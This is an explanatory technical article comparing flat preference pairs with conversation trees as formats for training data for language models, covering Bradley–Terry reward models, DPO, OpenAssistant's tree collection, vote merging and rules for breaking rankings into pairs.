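# Conversation Trees and Pairwise Comparisons as Formats for Preference Data

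## Preference data and the two formats

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of documents to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A model with only this training tends to ramble when asked a question. Further training turns it into an assistant, and part of that training usually relies on *preference data*, records of which of two or more model outputs a judge prefers. The judge can be a paid worker, a volunteer, a user of a finished product or another language model.

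Developers store these records in two main ways. A *flat pair* holds a *context* (everything in the conversation before the reply being judged), a preferred reply and a rejected reply, with no link to any other record. A *conversation tree* holds messages that branch from one opening prompt. A message in the tree can have several alternative next messages, which a judge ranks, and the conversation can continue from more than one of them. What the tree adds depends on how training uses each comparison.

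### Why comparisons

Training usually begins by having the model imitate good answers written by people. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the objective used for this training does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as a different choice of synonym. The model therefore needs another training signal to learn which errors matter.

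One way to collect feedback is to have people grade answers on a fixed scale. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that people asked for absolute numbers in early experiments struggled to make consistent fine distinctions. In the team's tests on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as numbers. Telling a good answer from a bad one is also much easier than writing a good one, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts among the core intuitions for why preference data work so well.

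A comparison records only that a judge preferred one reply to another, and both may be wrong. Judges also disagree. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other 73% of the time when comparing pairs of summaries, against 50% for random guessing. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other about 60% of the time when picking the best of four texts, against 25% for random guessing. A model of such judgements therefore has to use probabilities.

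### From a comparison to a score

A *reward model* is a model trained on preference data to give a reply a numerical score. Developers usually make one from a language model by adding a small layer that outputs a single number. The notation $r(x,y)$ means the score of reply $y$ in context $x$.

The usual link between scores and judgements is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance that one reply beats another depend only on the difference between their scores:

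$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the two scores are 1 and 0, the chance that a judge prefers the first reply is $e/(e+1)$, or about 73%. Scores of 101 and 100 give the same 73%, and equal scores give 50%.

Training runs this in reverse. The judgements are known and the scores are not, so the training procedure looks for scores that make the recorded judgements likely. For a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, the *pairwise loss* is

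$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

If the reward model gives two replies scores of 1 and 0, the loss is 0.31 if the judge preferred the higher-scoring reply and 1.31 if the judge preferred the other. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over the dataset.

Under the formula, adding 5 to the score of every reply in one context changes no probability, because both scores in each comparison rise by the same amount. This matters for trees because comparisons between replies in the same context never directly test whether a reply in one context deserves a higher score than a reply in another. A trained reward model will score both, but the difference between those scores depends on how the network has generalized.

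Bradley–Terry is also an assumption, and real judgements can break it. If judges usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can fit all of those preferences. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that in such cases the target of training is the set of Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the true ones, with more weight on pairs of replies that the dataset compares more often. So the choice of which replies to compare affects the scores, even if every judge is careful.

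In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the language model generates replies to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the language model to make high-scoring replies more probable. The objective also penalizes drift from the starting model, partly because the reward model's scores are reliable only for text that resembles its training data.

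*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses the same records and skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the RLHF objective with its penalty, for which the best possible language model has a known formula. Turning that formula round expresses the score in terms of the language model itself:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

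Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the trained model gives to the reply, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The term $Z(x)$ would be very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the context. Both replies in a pair have the same context, so it cancels in the difference between their scores. Write $g(y)$ for how far training has raised the log-probability of a reply above its value in the starting model. The pairwise loss then becomes

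$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big).$$

Minimizing this raises the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones, and it adjusts the model more for pairs it currently orders wrongly. The cancellation works only because the two replies answer the same context.

### One dialogue in both formats

Suppose a user asks about a wilting basil plant. A model offers three replies, a judge ranks them, and the conversation continues from both the best and second-best replies. The tree format stores this as ten messages, each with a pointer to the message it follows. The user wrote messages 1, 5 and 8.

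| Message | Follows | Text | Rank among its alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | My basil is wilting. What should I do? | |
| 2 | 1 | Is the soil dry or wet? | first |
| 3 | 1 | Water it every day. | second |
| 4 | 1 | Basil belongs to the mint family. | third |
| 5 | 2 | Soaking wet. | |
| 6 | 5 | Stop watering until the top of the soil dries. | first |
| 7 | 5 | Add some fertilizer. | second |
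| 8 | 3 | I did, and it looks worse. | |
| 9 | 8 | Then it may be drowning. Let the soil dry out. | first |
| 10 | 8 | Give it more time. | second |

A *thread* is one path from the opening prompt to a later message, such as 1, 2, 5, 6. *Siblings* are alternative replies to the same message in the same context, so 2, 3 and 4 are siblings, and so are 6 and 7. Messages 6 and 9 give nearly the same advice but are not siblings, because different conversations lead up to them.

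The same judgements as flat pairs take five rows. A slash separates the messages of a context.

| Row | Context | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | My basil is wilting. What should I do? | Is the soil dry or wet? | Water it every day. |
| B | My basil is wilting. What should I do? | Is the soil dry or wet? | Basil belongs to the mint family. |
| C | My basil is wilting. What should I do? | Water it every day. | Basil belongs to the mint family. |
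| D | My basil is wilting. What should I do? / Is the soil dry or wet? / Soaking wet. | Stop watering until the top of the soil dries. | Add some fertilizer. |
| E | My basil is wilting. What should I do? / Water it every day. / I did, and it looks worse. | Then it may be drowning. Let the soil dry out. | Give it more time. |

A reward model trained with the pairwise loss on these five rows gets every judgement in the tree. The rows lack only the links, and matching identical passages would restore most of those if no rows have been discarded. If a dataset keeps only one pair per context, such as rows A, D and E, the reply about the mint family cannot be recovered.

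Row E is the more interesting row because it shows how a model might recover after giving bad advice. It comes from continuing the conversation after a reply that the judge had ranked second. A collector who continues only from the winning reply will not get this row in either format. Part of the benefit that people credit to trees therefore comes from the choice of which conversations to continue and has little to do with how the data is stored.

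### Four properties that vary separately

Discussions of pairs and trees tend to conflate four things. One is *K*, the number of siblings that a judge ranks together, which is 3 at the first message of the basil conversation and 2 at later messages. A flat pair always shows two replies, but it may come from a ranking of nine.

The context is one message long in rows A to C and three messages long in rows D and E.

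Examples may or may not share an opening. All five rows start with the same question, whereas pairs drawn from unrelated prompts have nothing in common. Developers sometimes control this on purpose: OpenAI's InstructGPT team, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), looked for prompts with a long common prefix and removed them as duplicates. (Single replies can also share their first words and then diverge. The resulting *prefix tree* is a different object from a conversation tree.)

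The last property is whether a judgement compares single replies or whole conversations. A *turn-level preference* is a judgement about which next reply is better in a given context, and every judgement in the basil example is of this kind. A *conversation-level preference* is a judgement about which of two whole conversations is better. The tree contains two threads that end in sensible advice, one through message 2 and one through message 3, but no judge has compared them, and ranking the replies at every fork does not provide that comparison.

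These properties can be combined freely, as in the best-known flat dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless"). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was collected. A worker writes a message to the model, sees two replies and picks one. The dialogue continues from that reply, and the worker writes the next message. A typical conversation yields about four comparisons, so the fourth pair of replies follows three complete exchanges. The team gathered roughly 162,000 comparisons across all stages of the project. Workers could indicate how strong each preference was, but the team dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest as binary and equally weighted.

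HH-RLHF thus has K = 2 and turn-level judgements. Its contexts often run to several turns, so flat data can still be multi-turn. Pairs from the same conversation share their opening turns. As a tree, each conversation would be a single path with one leaf branching off at every turn for the unchosen reply, which nobody answers.

The rule for continuing a conversation also shaped the contexts. In the helpfulness task, workers picked the better reply, so conversations improved. In the red-teaming task, where workers tried to provoke harmful output, they picked the *more harmful* reply, and conversations got worse. Bai and colleagues came to think that this difference had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others working on harmlessness to continue from the better reply. Their account suggests that the choice of branch matters, although they had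 not yet tested this change. Their reward models were somewhat more accurate on the first turn of a conversation than on later turns, where accuracy was nearly constant.

Researchers can also build long contexts without live conversations. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released 40,476 human-judged pairs whose contexts average 3.5 turns. They took prompts from public collections of user conversations, had other models write new intermediate assistant turns, and asked annotators to judge only the last reply. A user's second message may therefore respond to a reply that has been replaced. Two datasets can have the same K and context length but differ in how well their turns fit together, which matters for claims about multi-turn behaviour.

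### From best-of-four to pairs, and back

Preference datasets have alternated between simpler and richer records. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) showed people four continuations of a text and asked for the best, reasoning that more options spread out the time spent reading the prompt. Their loss extends the Bradley–Terry formula to four candidates. The chance of choosing a reply with score $r$ is $e^{r}$ divided by the sum of $e^{r}$ over all four, so scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0 give the first reply a 48% chance. The choice leaves the order of the other three unknown. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues used pairs of summaries and released 64,832 comparisons. The InstructGPT team (March 2022) asked workers to rank four to nine replies, which speeds up collection because one ranking implies 6 to 36 pairs. HH-RLHF (April 2022) went back to two replies at a time, but within an ongoing dialogue.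 OpenAssistant, which volunteers built and released in 2023, is the main open dataset of conversation trees.

Open preference datasets of 2025 and 2026 mostly use flat pairs. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five widely used open DPO datasets, all of which supply a chosen and a rejected reply for each prompt. Pukdee and colleagues describe the typical dataset of 2026 as triplets of context, preferred reply and rejected reply. Lambert names the HelpSteer series, which includes HelpSteer3-Preference, as the largest recent collection of human judgements released for language models.

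Some of these pairs come from larger sets of rated replies. UltraFeedback, one of the five datasets, has ratings for several replies to each prompt. Lambert describes the common way of turning these into pairs, which is to match the highest-rated reply with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. This discards the other replies, and a plain binary pair also omits the size of the rating gap. The recorded preference is not always reliable either. Djuhera and colleagues scored the pairs with an independent reward model, which agreed with the recorded preference only 70% to 80% of the time in four of the five datasets. Some of that disagreement must come from errors in the reward model, but near-identical replies probably account for part of it, and a binary pair does not distinguish a near-tie from a clear win.

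## How a conversation tree is collected and used

OpenAssistant was a project to create open data and open models for chat assistants. Its dataset of conversation trees is called OASST1. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks.

As in the basil example, each message has one of two roles, *prompter* or *assistant*, and the roles alternate along every thread. The project avoided the word "user" for the first role because the website's users, who were volunteers, wrote both sides. A person or a machine can fill either role, but only 8,576 of the 161,443 messages are labelled synthetic. People submitted the rest, though some volunteers pasted in answers from ChatGPT, and the project's filters probably missed a few of those. Even so, OASST1 differs sharply from HH-RLHF, in which people judged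 replies that a model had generated.

Assistant replies with siblings also carry a rank, and OpenAssistant gives the most preferred reply rank 0. OpenAssistant publishes the data both as nested trees and as a table with one message per row. Two columns of the table, the message's identifier and its parent's identifier, are enough to rebuild every tree.

### One task at a time

No volunteer had to carry a whole conversation. The website handed out small jobs, and many trees advanced in parallel, so a volunteer who left after one job still contributed something complete. There were five kinds of job:

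- Write an opening prompt. Volunteers liked this so much that the project chose which prompts to continue by lottery.
- Reply as the assistant. This often required outside research, and it earned extra points on the site's leaderboards.
- Reply as the prompter, for instance by asking for clarification or changing direction. Here the project wanted variety more than polish.
- Label a message for spam and rule violations, and rate qualities such as creativity and politeness on a five-point scale.
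- Rank two or more assistant replies to the same message, with the preceding conversation on screen.

Under the guidelines, rankers were to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first and disregard length and their own beliefs. They were to rank a reply that admitted not knowing the answer below a correct reply but above an incorrect one. They could also mark all the replies as factually incorrect, which a comparison alone cannot show.

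Because the work is split this way, successive messages in a thread can come from different people, and a follow-up is often one volunteer's guess at what somebody else would ask next. The thread is a plausible conversation, but it may not record one person trying to get something done. The follow-up does respond to the reply above it, though, which is not guaranteed in HelpSteer3-Preference, where models rewrote the intermediate turns.

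Each tree begins as a single prompt, which several volunteers review. If they find spam or unsuitable content, the tree enters a state called "aborted low-grade" and grows no further. If the prompt passes, the tree enters the growing state, and the website issues tasks for it until it reaches its target size or another limit. The parameter list also includes a ranking state and a backlog of trees waiting to enter it, so at least some trees seem to have received their rankings only after they had grown. Moderators can delete messages during this process, but everything below a deleted message must also be removed, including acceptable replies. Separate single-turn pairs do not have this problem, because no record depends on another.

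Kilcher and colleagues changed the settings during collection. The published ones are these:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Maximum depth of a tree | 5 |
| Maximum replies to one message | 2 |
| Prompter replies to each assistant reply | 1 |
| Target size of a tree | 9 messages |
| Reviews of each message | 3 |
| Rankings each reply takes part in | 3 |

When the website picked a message for someone to answer, it favoured messages with fewer than two replies. This rule is sensible for preference data because a message with a single reply yields no comparison.

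### What nine messages buy

A full tree under these settings has one opening prompt, two assistant replies to it, one follow-up to each of those replies, and two assistant replies to each follow-up. That makes 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9 messages. The assistant replies form three sibling pairs, one after the opening prompt and one after each follow-up.

Nine messages could also make three separate single-turn pairs, each with its own prompt and two replies. Or they could make one path in the style of HH-RLHF, where the conversation continues only from the chosen reply.

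| Layout | Opening prompts | Follow-ups | Assistant replies | Sibling pairs | Messages in the context of each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate pairs | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| One path | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1, 3, 5 |
| OpenAssistant tree | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1, 3, 3 |

In all three layouts, each comparison requires one prompter message and two assistant replies. The tree has two more comparisons with multi-turn context than separate pairs do, but two fewer independent prompts. It has no more multi-turn comparisons than the path, and the path reaches a longer context. The tree adds a comparison made after the *worse* of the first two replies, because every assistant reply gets a follow-up whatever its rank. Row E in the basil example is a record of this kind.

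The tree also takes the same number of tasks as three separate pairs. With three reviews per message and three rankings per set of siblings, its nine messages need 9 writing tasks, 27 reviews and 9 rankings, or 45 tasks in total, if reviewers reject nothing. The tree takes more reading, though, because anyone who reviews or ranks a later reply has to read the conversation that led to it.

Whether the swap is worthwhile depends on how much a new prompt adds to training. Prompts were not scarce for OpenAssistant. Of the 66,497 trees in the full release, 52,159 (about 78%) are single prompts that had received no answer, so the total is a poor measure of how much tree-structured data exists. Kilcher and colleagues count 10,968 trees as complete. These contain 92,365 messages, or 8.4 per tree, close to the target of nine. The file that OpenAssistant recommends for most training leaves out spam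 and deleted messages, and has 10,364 trees and 88,838 messages.

If a message can have only two replies, K is 2 and judges rank a single pair. The settings varied, so some sets of siblings may be larger, but the release's totals allow a rough check. The dataset has 69,614 assistant replies and, excluding prompts still without an answer, 39,670 prompter messages, an average of 1.75 replies per prompter message. The average for messages that did get an answer must be at least that, because the 39,670 can include unanswered follow-ups at the ends of branches. An average cannot rule out a mixture of single replies and larger sets, but this one puts OASST1 much closer to pairwise data than to the rankings of four to nine replies that the InstructGPT team collected.

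### Merging rankings that disagree

Several volunteers rank the same replies, and they will not always agree. OpenAssistant merges their rankings with *ranked pairs*, a voting method that T. N. Tideman published in 1987. It works in four steps:

1. For every two replies, count how many rankers preferred each one.
2. Sort the resulting majorities from strongest to weakest.
3. Accept them in that order, but skip any majority that would create a loop with those already accepted.
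4. Read off the final order by repeatedly taking the reply that no remaining reply beats.

In an example from Kilcher and colleagues, two rankers order the replies A, B, C and a third orders them B, A, C. All three put both A and B above C, so the method accepts those results first. It then accepts A over B, which won by two votes to one. These results don't form a loop, so the merged order is A, B, C.

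The third step matters only when majorities contradict one another. Suppose that, of seven voters, three choose the order A, B, C, two choose B, C, A, and two choose C, A, B. Then A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. No ranking can agree with all three majorities. The method accepts the two larger majorities and skips the smallest, which again gives A, B, C. A reward model trained on this ranking will learn from the pair "A over C", although four of the seven people preferred C.

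With two replies, there is only one pair, so no loop is possible and ranked pairs reduces to a majority vote among the three rankings. This is the case for trees collected under the published settings.

The merged rank, like a binary pair, does not show how close the vote was. In the message record that OpenAssistant documents, a reply has a rank but no vote count, so a unanimous preference looks the same as a two-to-one vote.

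### From the tree to training data

Developers rarely train on a tree as such. They extract threads or siblings from it, depending on the stage of training.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers, uses the thread as its unit. Kilcher and colleagues sample threads and train the model to predict only the assistant's words, with the prompter's messages as context. The nine-message tree contains four threads that run from the opening prompt to a final reply. Each first-level reply appears in two of them, so a developer who uses every assistant turn in every thread will train on those replies twice.

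Some software does use every thread. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.oasst* (2025) walks through each tree and writes out all its threads as separate conversations. The code ignores the ranks, so the lowest-ranked reply becomes an example to imitate, just like the highest-ranked one. It also starts from the file of all trees, which includes trees that stopped growing because of low quality, and drops only the prompts that have no reply. It splits training from validation data by tree, which keeps threads with a shared opening in the same set. A random split by thread would let a model see the start of a validation conversation during training.

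To train the reward model, OpenAssistant applied the pairwise loss to every pair of siblings with different ranks, which gives three comparisons from the nine-message tree.

Reinforcement learning then needs only prompts, because the language model writes its own replies. Prompts that never grew into a tree can still be useful for this step.

A simpler option is to keep only the best-ranked reply at every level and discard the rest. This reduces the nine-message tree to one thread of four messages, which includes two of the tree's six assistant replies. OpenAssistant trained a model called falcon-40b-sft-top1 this way. *QLoRA* (2023), which introduced a method for fine-tuning large models with much less memory, also used only the top-ranked replies. It reduced OASST1 to 9,209 conversations and used them to train a family of chatbots called Guanaco. Because this approach uses rankings only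 as a filter, the training data contains no rejected replies and no examples of a conversation recovering from one.

### How well the models did

OpenAssistant's models came close to ChatGPT on some measures and fell far short on others. Kilcher and colleagues report a preference study in which people chose OpenAssistant's replies 48.3% of the time and those of GPT-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, 51.7% of the time. The table below shows the models' benchmark results, which are more mixed. The Elo rating comes from a language model that judged chat replies, OpenAI Evals is a broad collection of tests, and HumanEval tests programming. Higher scores are better throughout.

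| Model | Training | Elo | OpenAI Evals | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | OpenAI's own | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Falcon 40B | top-ranked threads only | 1192 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Falcon 40B | OASST1 mixed with other datasets | 1053 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| LLaMA 30B | supervised fine-tuning | 979 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| LLaMA 30B | RLHF | 1068 | 0.51 | 0.15 |

The Falcon model trained on top-ranked threads has the highest chat rating in the table, above GPT-3.5-turbo, but some of the lowest scores on the other two tests. Training on the mixed dataset gave a lower chat rating but better scores on those tests. This comparison does not isolate the effect of using only top-ranked threads, because the mixed dataset also added code, school mathematics and conversations from other sources.

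Kilcher and colleagues also write that models trained on their data consistently beat the corresponding base models on a set of standard language tests. Falcon's score rose from 72.3 to 74.0 when it was trained on top-ranked threads, but the smaller Pythia 12B's score fell slightly, from 60.33 to 60.28.

The two LLaMA rows are the most relevant to preference data, because RLHF is the stage that uses the sibling rankings. After RLHF, the chat rating rose by 89 points, which corresponds to winning about 63% of head-to-head comparisons. The score on OpenAI Evals barely changed, and the programming score fell. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that their RLHF models did not show the uniform and significant improvement over supervised fine-tuning that the InstructGPT team had reported.

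They suspect that the source of the ranked replies is part of the reason. The InstructGPT team had people rank replies from its own fine-tuned model. OpenAssistant's reward model learned mainly from replies that people had written, but was then used to score replies that a language model had generated. Model-generated replies contain different mistakes, and a reward model is least reliable on text unlike its training data. The explanation is plausible, but Kilcher and colleagues had not yet tested it. They planned to do so by collecting rankings of their own models' replies. If they are right, this part of the weakness does not come from the tree format, since a developer could grow a tree from model-generated replies or fill a flat dataset with human-written ones.

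Guanaco was trained on only the top path of each conversation tree. On a benchmark of 80 prompts, GPT-4 scored each model's answers relative to ChatGPT's. The 33-billion-parameter Guanaco reached 97.8% of ChatGPT's score. OpenAssistant's own RLHF model, with the same number of parameters and built on the same dataset, reached 94.9%. This suggests that the rejected replies and the extra RLHF stage added little detectable benefit on this benchmark. It isn't evidence that discarding the rejected replies is better, because the margin of error on each score is about 4.5 points.

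At 13 billion parameters, Guanaco, which was trained on OASST1, scored 90.4% on the same benchmark, while a model trained on the preferred replies in HH-RLHF scored 62.5%. *QLoRA* reduced both datasets to single replies or single threads before training, so neither model learned from a comparison or a branch. The datasets also differ in who wrote the answers, in language and in subject matter, and any of these is a more likely cause of the gap than OASST1 being a tree and HH-RLHF being flat. Size does not explain the gap either, because HH-RLHF supplied 160,800 examples and OASST1 only 9,209.

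None of these experiments compares a model trained on a tree with one trained on flat pairs while keeping the authors, prompts and budget the same. OpenAssistant's results show that people can build useful assistants from tree data, but not that the tree structure made those assistants useful.

### Several replies per turn without the full tree

OpenAssistant's guidelines told rankers to set aside their personal beliefs, and the project merged their votes into one consensus. The annotators were a fairly narrow group, 89% male with a median age of 26. Two later collections were designed to record disagreement instead, and both offer more than two replies at some turns.

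The first is PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). It contains 8,011 live conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. A participant writes an opening message, sees replies from up to four models, and rates each reply with a slider that records a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The highest-rated model, with ties broken at random, continues the conversation and gives two replies at each later turn. Conversations average 3.4 turns. The scores preserve the strength of a preference, and researchers can convert them into a ranking but can't recover them from one.

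PRISM drops the losing models after the first turn, so it has no equivalent of the second branch in OpenAssistant's tree. K also depends on the length of the context, because the number of replies then falls from four to two. Four replies give six pairs and two give one, so the opening turns could supply about 48,000 pairs and the later turns about 19,000. Roughly 70% of the possible comparisons therefore have only a single message as context, even though every conversation is multi-turn. The later comparisons are also harder to learn from, because both replies come from the same model. Kirk and colleagues found that such replies are more alike in style and content than replies from different models, and that participants score them closer together. If a reward model does worse on later turns of PRISM, the cause could be the longer contexts or just the similarity of the replies. *PRISM-X*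 (2026) uses the data for experiments in fine-tuning models to individual people.

Meta's Community Alignment, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), is larger and keeps K at 4 throughout. In conversations of two to four turns, annotators in five countries chose the best of four replies at each turn and wrote every user message after the first. The dataset has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people. Each comparison is one choice from four replies, so the figure is not directly comparable with the number of pairs in HH-RLHF. As in the best-of-four judgements that Ziegler and colleagues collected, the three losing replies are unranked.

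For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same replies, and each then wrote their own next message. Each annotator followed only one conversation, but combining the conversations that share a prompt would form something close to a tree, with one opening and many continuations.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much the choice of candidate replies matters when their number is fixed. They built three versions of a dataset from opening prompts in PRISM, each with four replies per prompt. In the first, one model generated the four replies independently. The second kept PRISM's original replies, which came from 21 models. In the third, one model wrote all four replies together and was instructed to make them represent diverse values. A GPT-4o judge then picked the replies that best matched a given outlook, such as traditional values, and the team trained models on those choices.

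With DPO and a Llama model of 8 billion parameters, the version trained towards traditional values beat the original model 49% of the time with independent replies, which is no better than chance, 56% with replies from 21 models and 81% with the deliberately varied set. The same judge labelled the training data and scored the results, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the pattern held across the other values and training methods with few exceptions. If four sibling replies all take the same outlook, a reward model learns almost nothing from their ranking about whether people would have preferred a different one. Community Alignment therefore used the varied sampling for three of the four replies at the opening turn, where the fourth is a default reply, and for all four at later turns.

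## Turning a ranking into pairs

Suppose a judge ranks four replies to one prompt, A over B over C over D. The pairwise loss and DPO both compare two replies at a time, so a developer using either must first split the ranking into pairs. Statisticians call this step *rank breaking*. The rule for choosing pairs determines how much of the ranking is kept and whether the learned scores are accurate.

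### Five rules

| Rule | Pairs from the ranking A, B, C, D | Pairs when K = 4 | Pairs for any K |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D, C over D | 6 | K(K − 1)/2 |
| Neighbours only | A over B, B over C, C over D | 3 | K − 1 |
| Best against each other reply | A over B, A over C, A over D | 3 | K − 1 |
| Best against worst | A over D | 1 | 1 |
| Best against a random other | one of A over B, A over C, A over D | 1 | 1 |

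Taking all pairs preserves everything in the ranking. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) gives the number of pairs when a judge ranks only the top $m$ of $k$ items as $m(2k-m-1)/2$. A judge who names the best and second-best of four replies supplies five pairs, and only the comparison between the other two replies is missing.

Using only neighbouring pairs also preserves the full order, since chaining the three pairs rebuilds the ranking. It leaves out wider contrasts, such as A over D, so the training data contains only the closest comparisons.

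Pairing the best reply with each of the others keeps the winner but loses the order of B, C and D. If judges only pick a favourite, these are the only pairs available. In Meta's Community Alignment, judges pick the best of four replies, and their choices would make about 700,000 pairs.

Pairing the best reply with the worst drops B and C, half of what the judge read. The remaining pair has the widest gap, so its label is the least likely to be wrong. Pairing the best reply with a random other one also drops two replies per prompt, but over many prompts it gives a mix of easy and hard contrasts. Hugging Face used the random rule on UltraFeedback to train its chat model Zephyr.

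### Why six pairs are not six observations

Four replies form six pairs, and judging each pair separately can produce $2^6 = 64$ different sets of results. Only 24 of these match a ranking, because the other 40 contain a loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Once a judge has ranked A over B and B over C, the pair "A over C" follows and is not a new observation.

Pairs taken from the same ranking also share errors. If the judge overlooks an invented fact in A, all three of A's pairs are affected. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) describes a judge who perceives each item's true score plus random noise, then sorts the items by these perceived scores. In this model, ranking four replies involves four draws of noise, whereas six separate comparisons would involve twelve.

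The InstructGPT team ran into this problem with its rankings of four to nine replies. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that shuffling all the pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass, learning quirks of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones. In a ranking of nine, each reply appears in eight pairs. Shuffling scatters those pairs, so the reward model can update on the same text eight times in one pass, and the team's model tended to overfit when trained on the same data more than once.

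The team's solution was to keep all the pairs from a prompt together and treat them as one training example. The reward model then reads each of the nine replies once and computes all 36 score differences from the nine scores, which is also much cheaper than processing each pair separately. Accuracy and loss on held-out data improved a lot. For a single prompt, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(w,l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2},$$

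where the sum runs over all the pairs in the ranking.

The division stops long rankings from dominating the loss. Without it, a ranking of four contributes 6 terms and a ranking of nine contributes 36. In a dataset with equal numbers of each, the rankings of nine would supply 86% of the terms. Lambert describes the combination of grouping and averaging as standard practice, but the two solve different problems. If every ranking had the same K, averaging would only rescale the loss, while grouping would still prevent the repeated updates.

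Weighting every prompt equally is also a design decision, since a ranking of nine replies contains more information than a ranking of four. The judge in effect makes eight successive choices (the best reply, then the best of the rest, and so on) instead of three. Weighting by the number of choices would give a ratio of 8 to 3, between the 36 to 6 of unweighted pairs and the 1 to 1 of the InstructGPT loss. Equal weights seem sensible if the main danger is overfitting to particular prompts, as it was for the InstructGPT team.

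The same danger is greater in data that nobody collected as rankings. Stanford's Human Preferences dataset (2023) has 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments, and both comments in a pair reply to the same post. A comment counts as preferred if it was posted later than the other and has a higher score, because earlier comments get more exposure. With up to 50 comments collected per post, a single post could in principle give 1,225 pairs, although other filters keep the real numbers much lower. A small share of the posts supplies many of the pairs.

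Because the same comment appears in several pairs, the dataset card advises developers to train for fewer passes and to consider limiting the number of pairs from any one post. It also suggests keeping only pairs with a large gap between the scores. In one run on cooking questions, the creators kept at most five pairs per post and required the preferred comment to have at least twice the other's score. These changes improved the model's accuracy on held-out preferences with a score ratio below 3.5, and the creators saw no real downside above that. Since the run made both changes at once, it is unclear how much the cap on pairs contributed.

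### Which rules recover the true scores

More prompts will reduce overfitting, but some rules give wrong scores no matter how much data there is. A rule is *consistent* if the estimated scores approach the true ones as the number of rankings grows. Whether a rule is consistent depends on how judges produce rankings. The usual assumption is the Plackett–Luce model, in which a judge picks the best reply, then the best of those remaining, and so on, choosing each reply with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its true score.

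Suppose replies A, B and C have $e^{r}$ values of 4, 2 and 1. In a direct comparison, A should beat B two times out of three and C four times out of five. The ranking A, B, C has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21, and the same method gives the probabilities of the other five rankings.

Now take neighbours only and look at A and C. A comes directly above C in the rankings A, C, B and B, A, C, which have a combined probability of 44/105. C comes directly above A in the rankings B, C, A and C, A, B, with a combined probability of 16/105. So A wins 44 out of every 60 stored comparisons with C, or 73%, when the true figure is 80%. The same calculation for the other rules gives this:

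| Rule | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True chance | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| All pairs | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| Best against each other reply | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| Best against a random other | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| Neighbours only | 63% | 65% | 73% |
| Best against worst | 77% | 71% | 89% |

Using only neighbouring pairs makes the replies look too similar. A and C are neighbours only when B does not fall between them, so this method leaves out the A and C pair from many of the rankings in which A finished well ahead of C. Pairing only the best reply with the worst makes the replies look too different, because it compares A and C only when they finish at opposite ends.

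Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues proved the general version of this in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (2013). Under the Plackett–Luce model, using all pairs gives a consistent estimate, and so does comparing each of the top few items with every item below it. Using only neighbouring pairs gives a consistent estimate only in the trivial case where all the items have the same true score.

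A year later, *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2014) gave the exact condition for rules that choose pairs by their positions in the ranking. If such a rule compares the item in some position with *any* lower item, it must compare it with *every* lower item. Comparing the best reply with each of the others meets this condition. Comparing only neighbours fails, because A is compared with B but not with C or D, and comparing only the best with the worst fails because A is compared with D alone.

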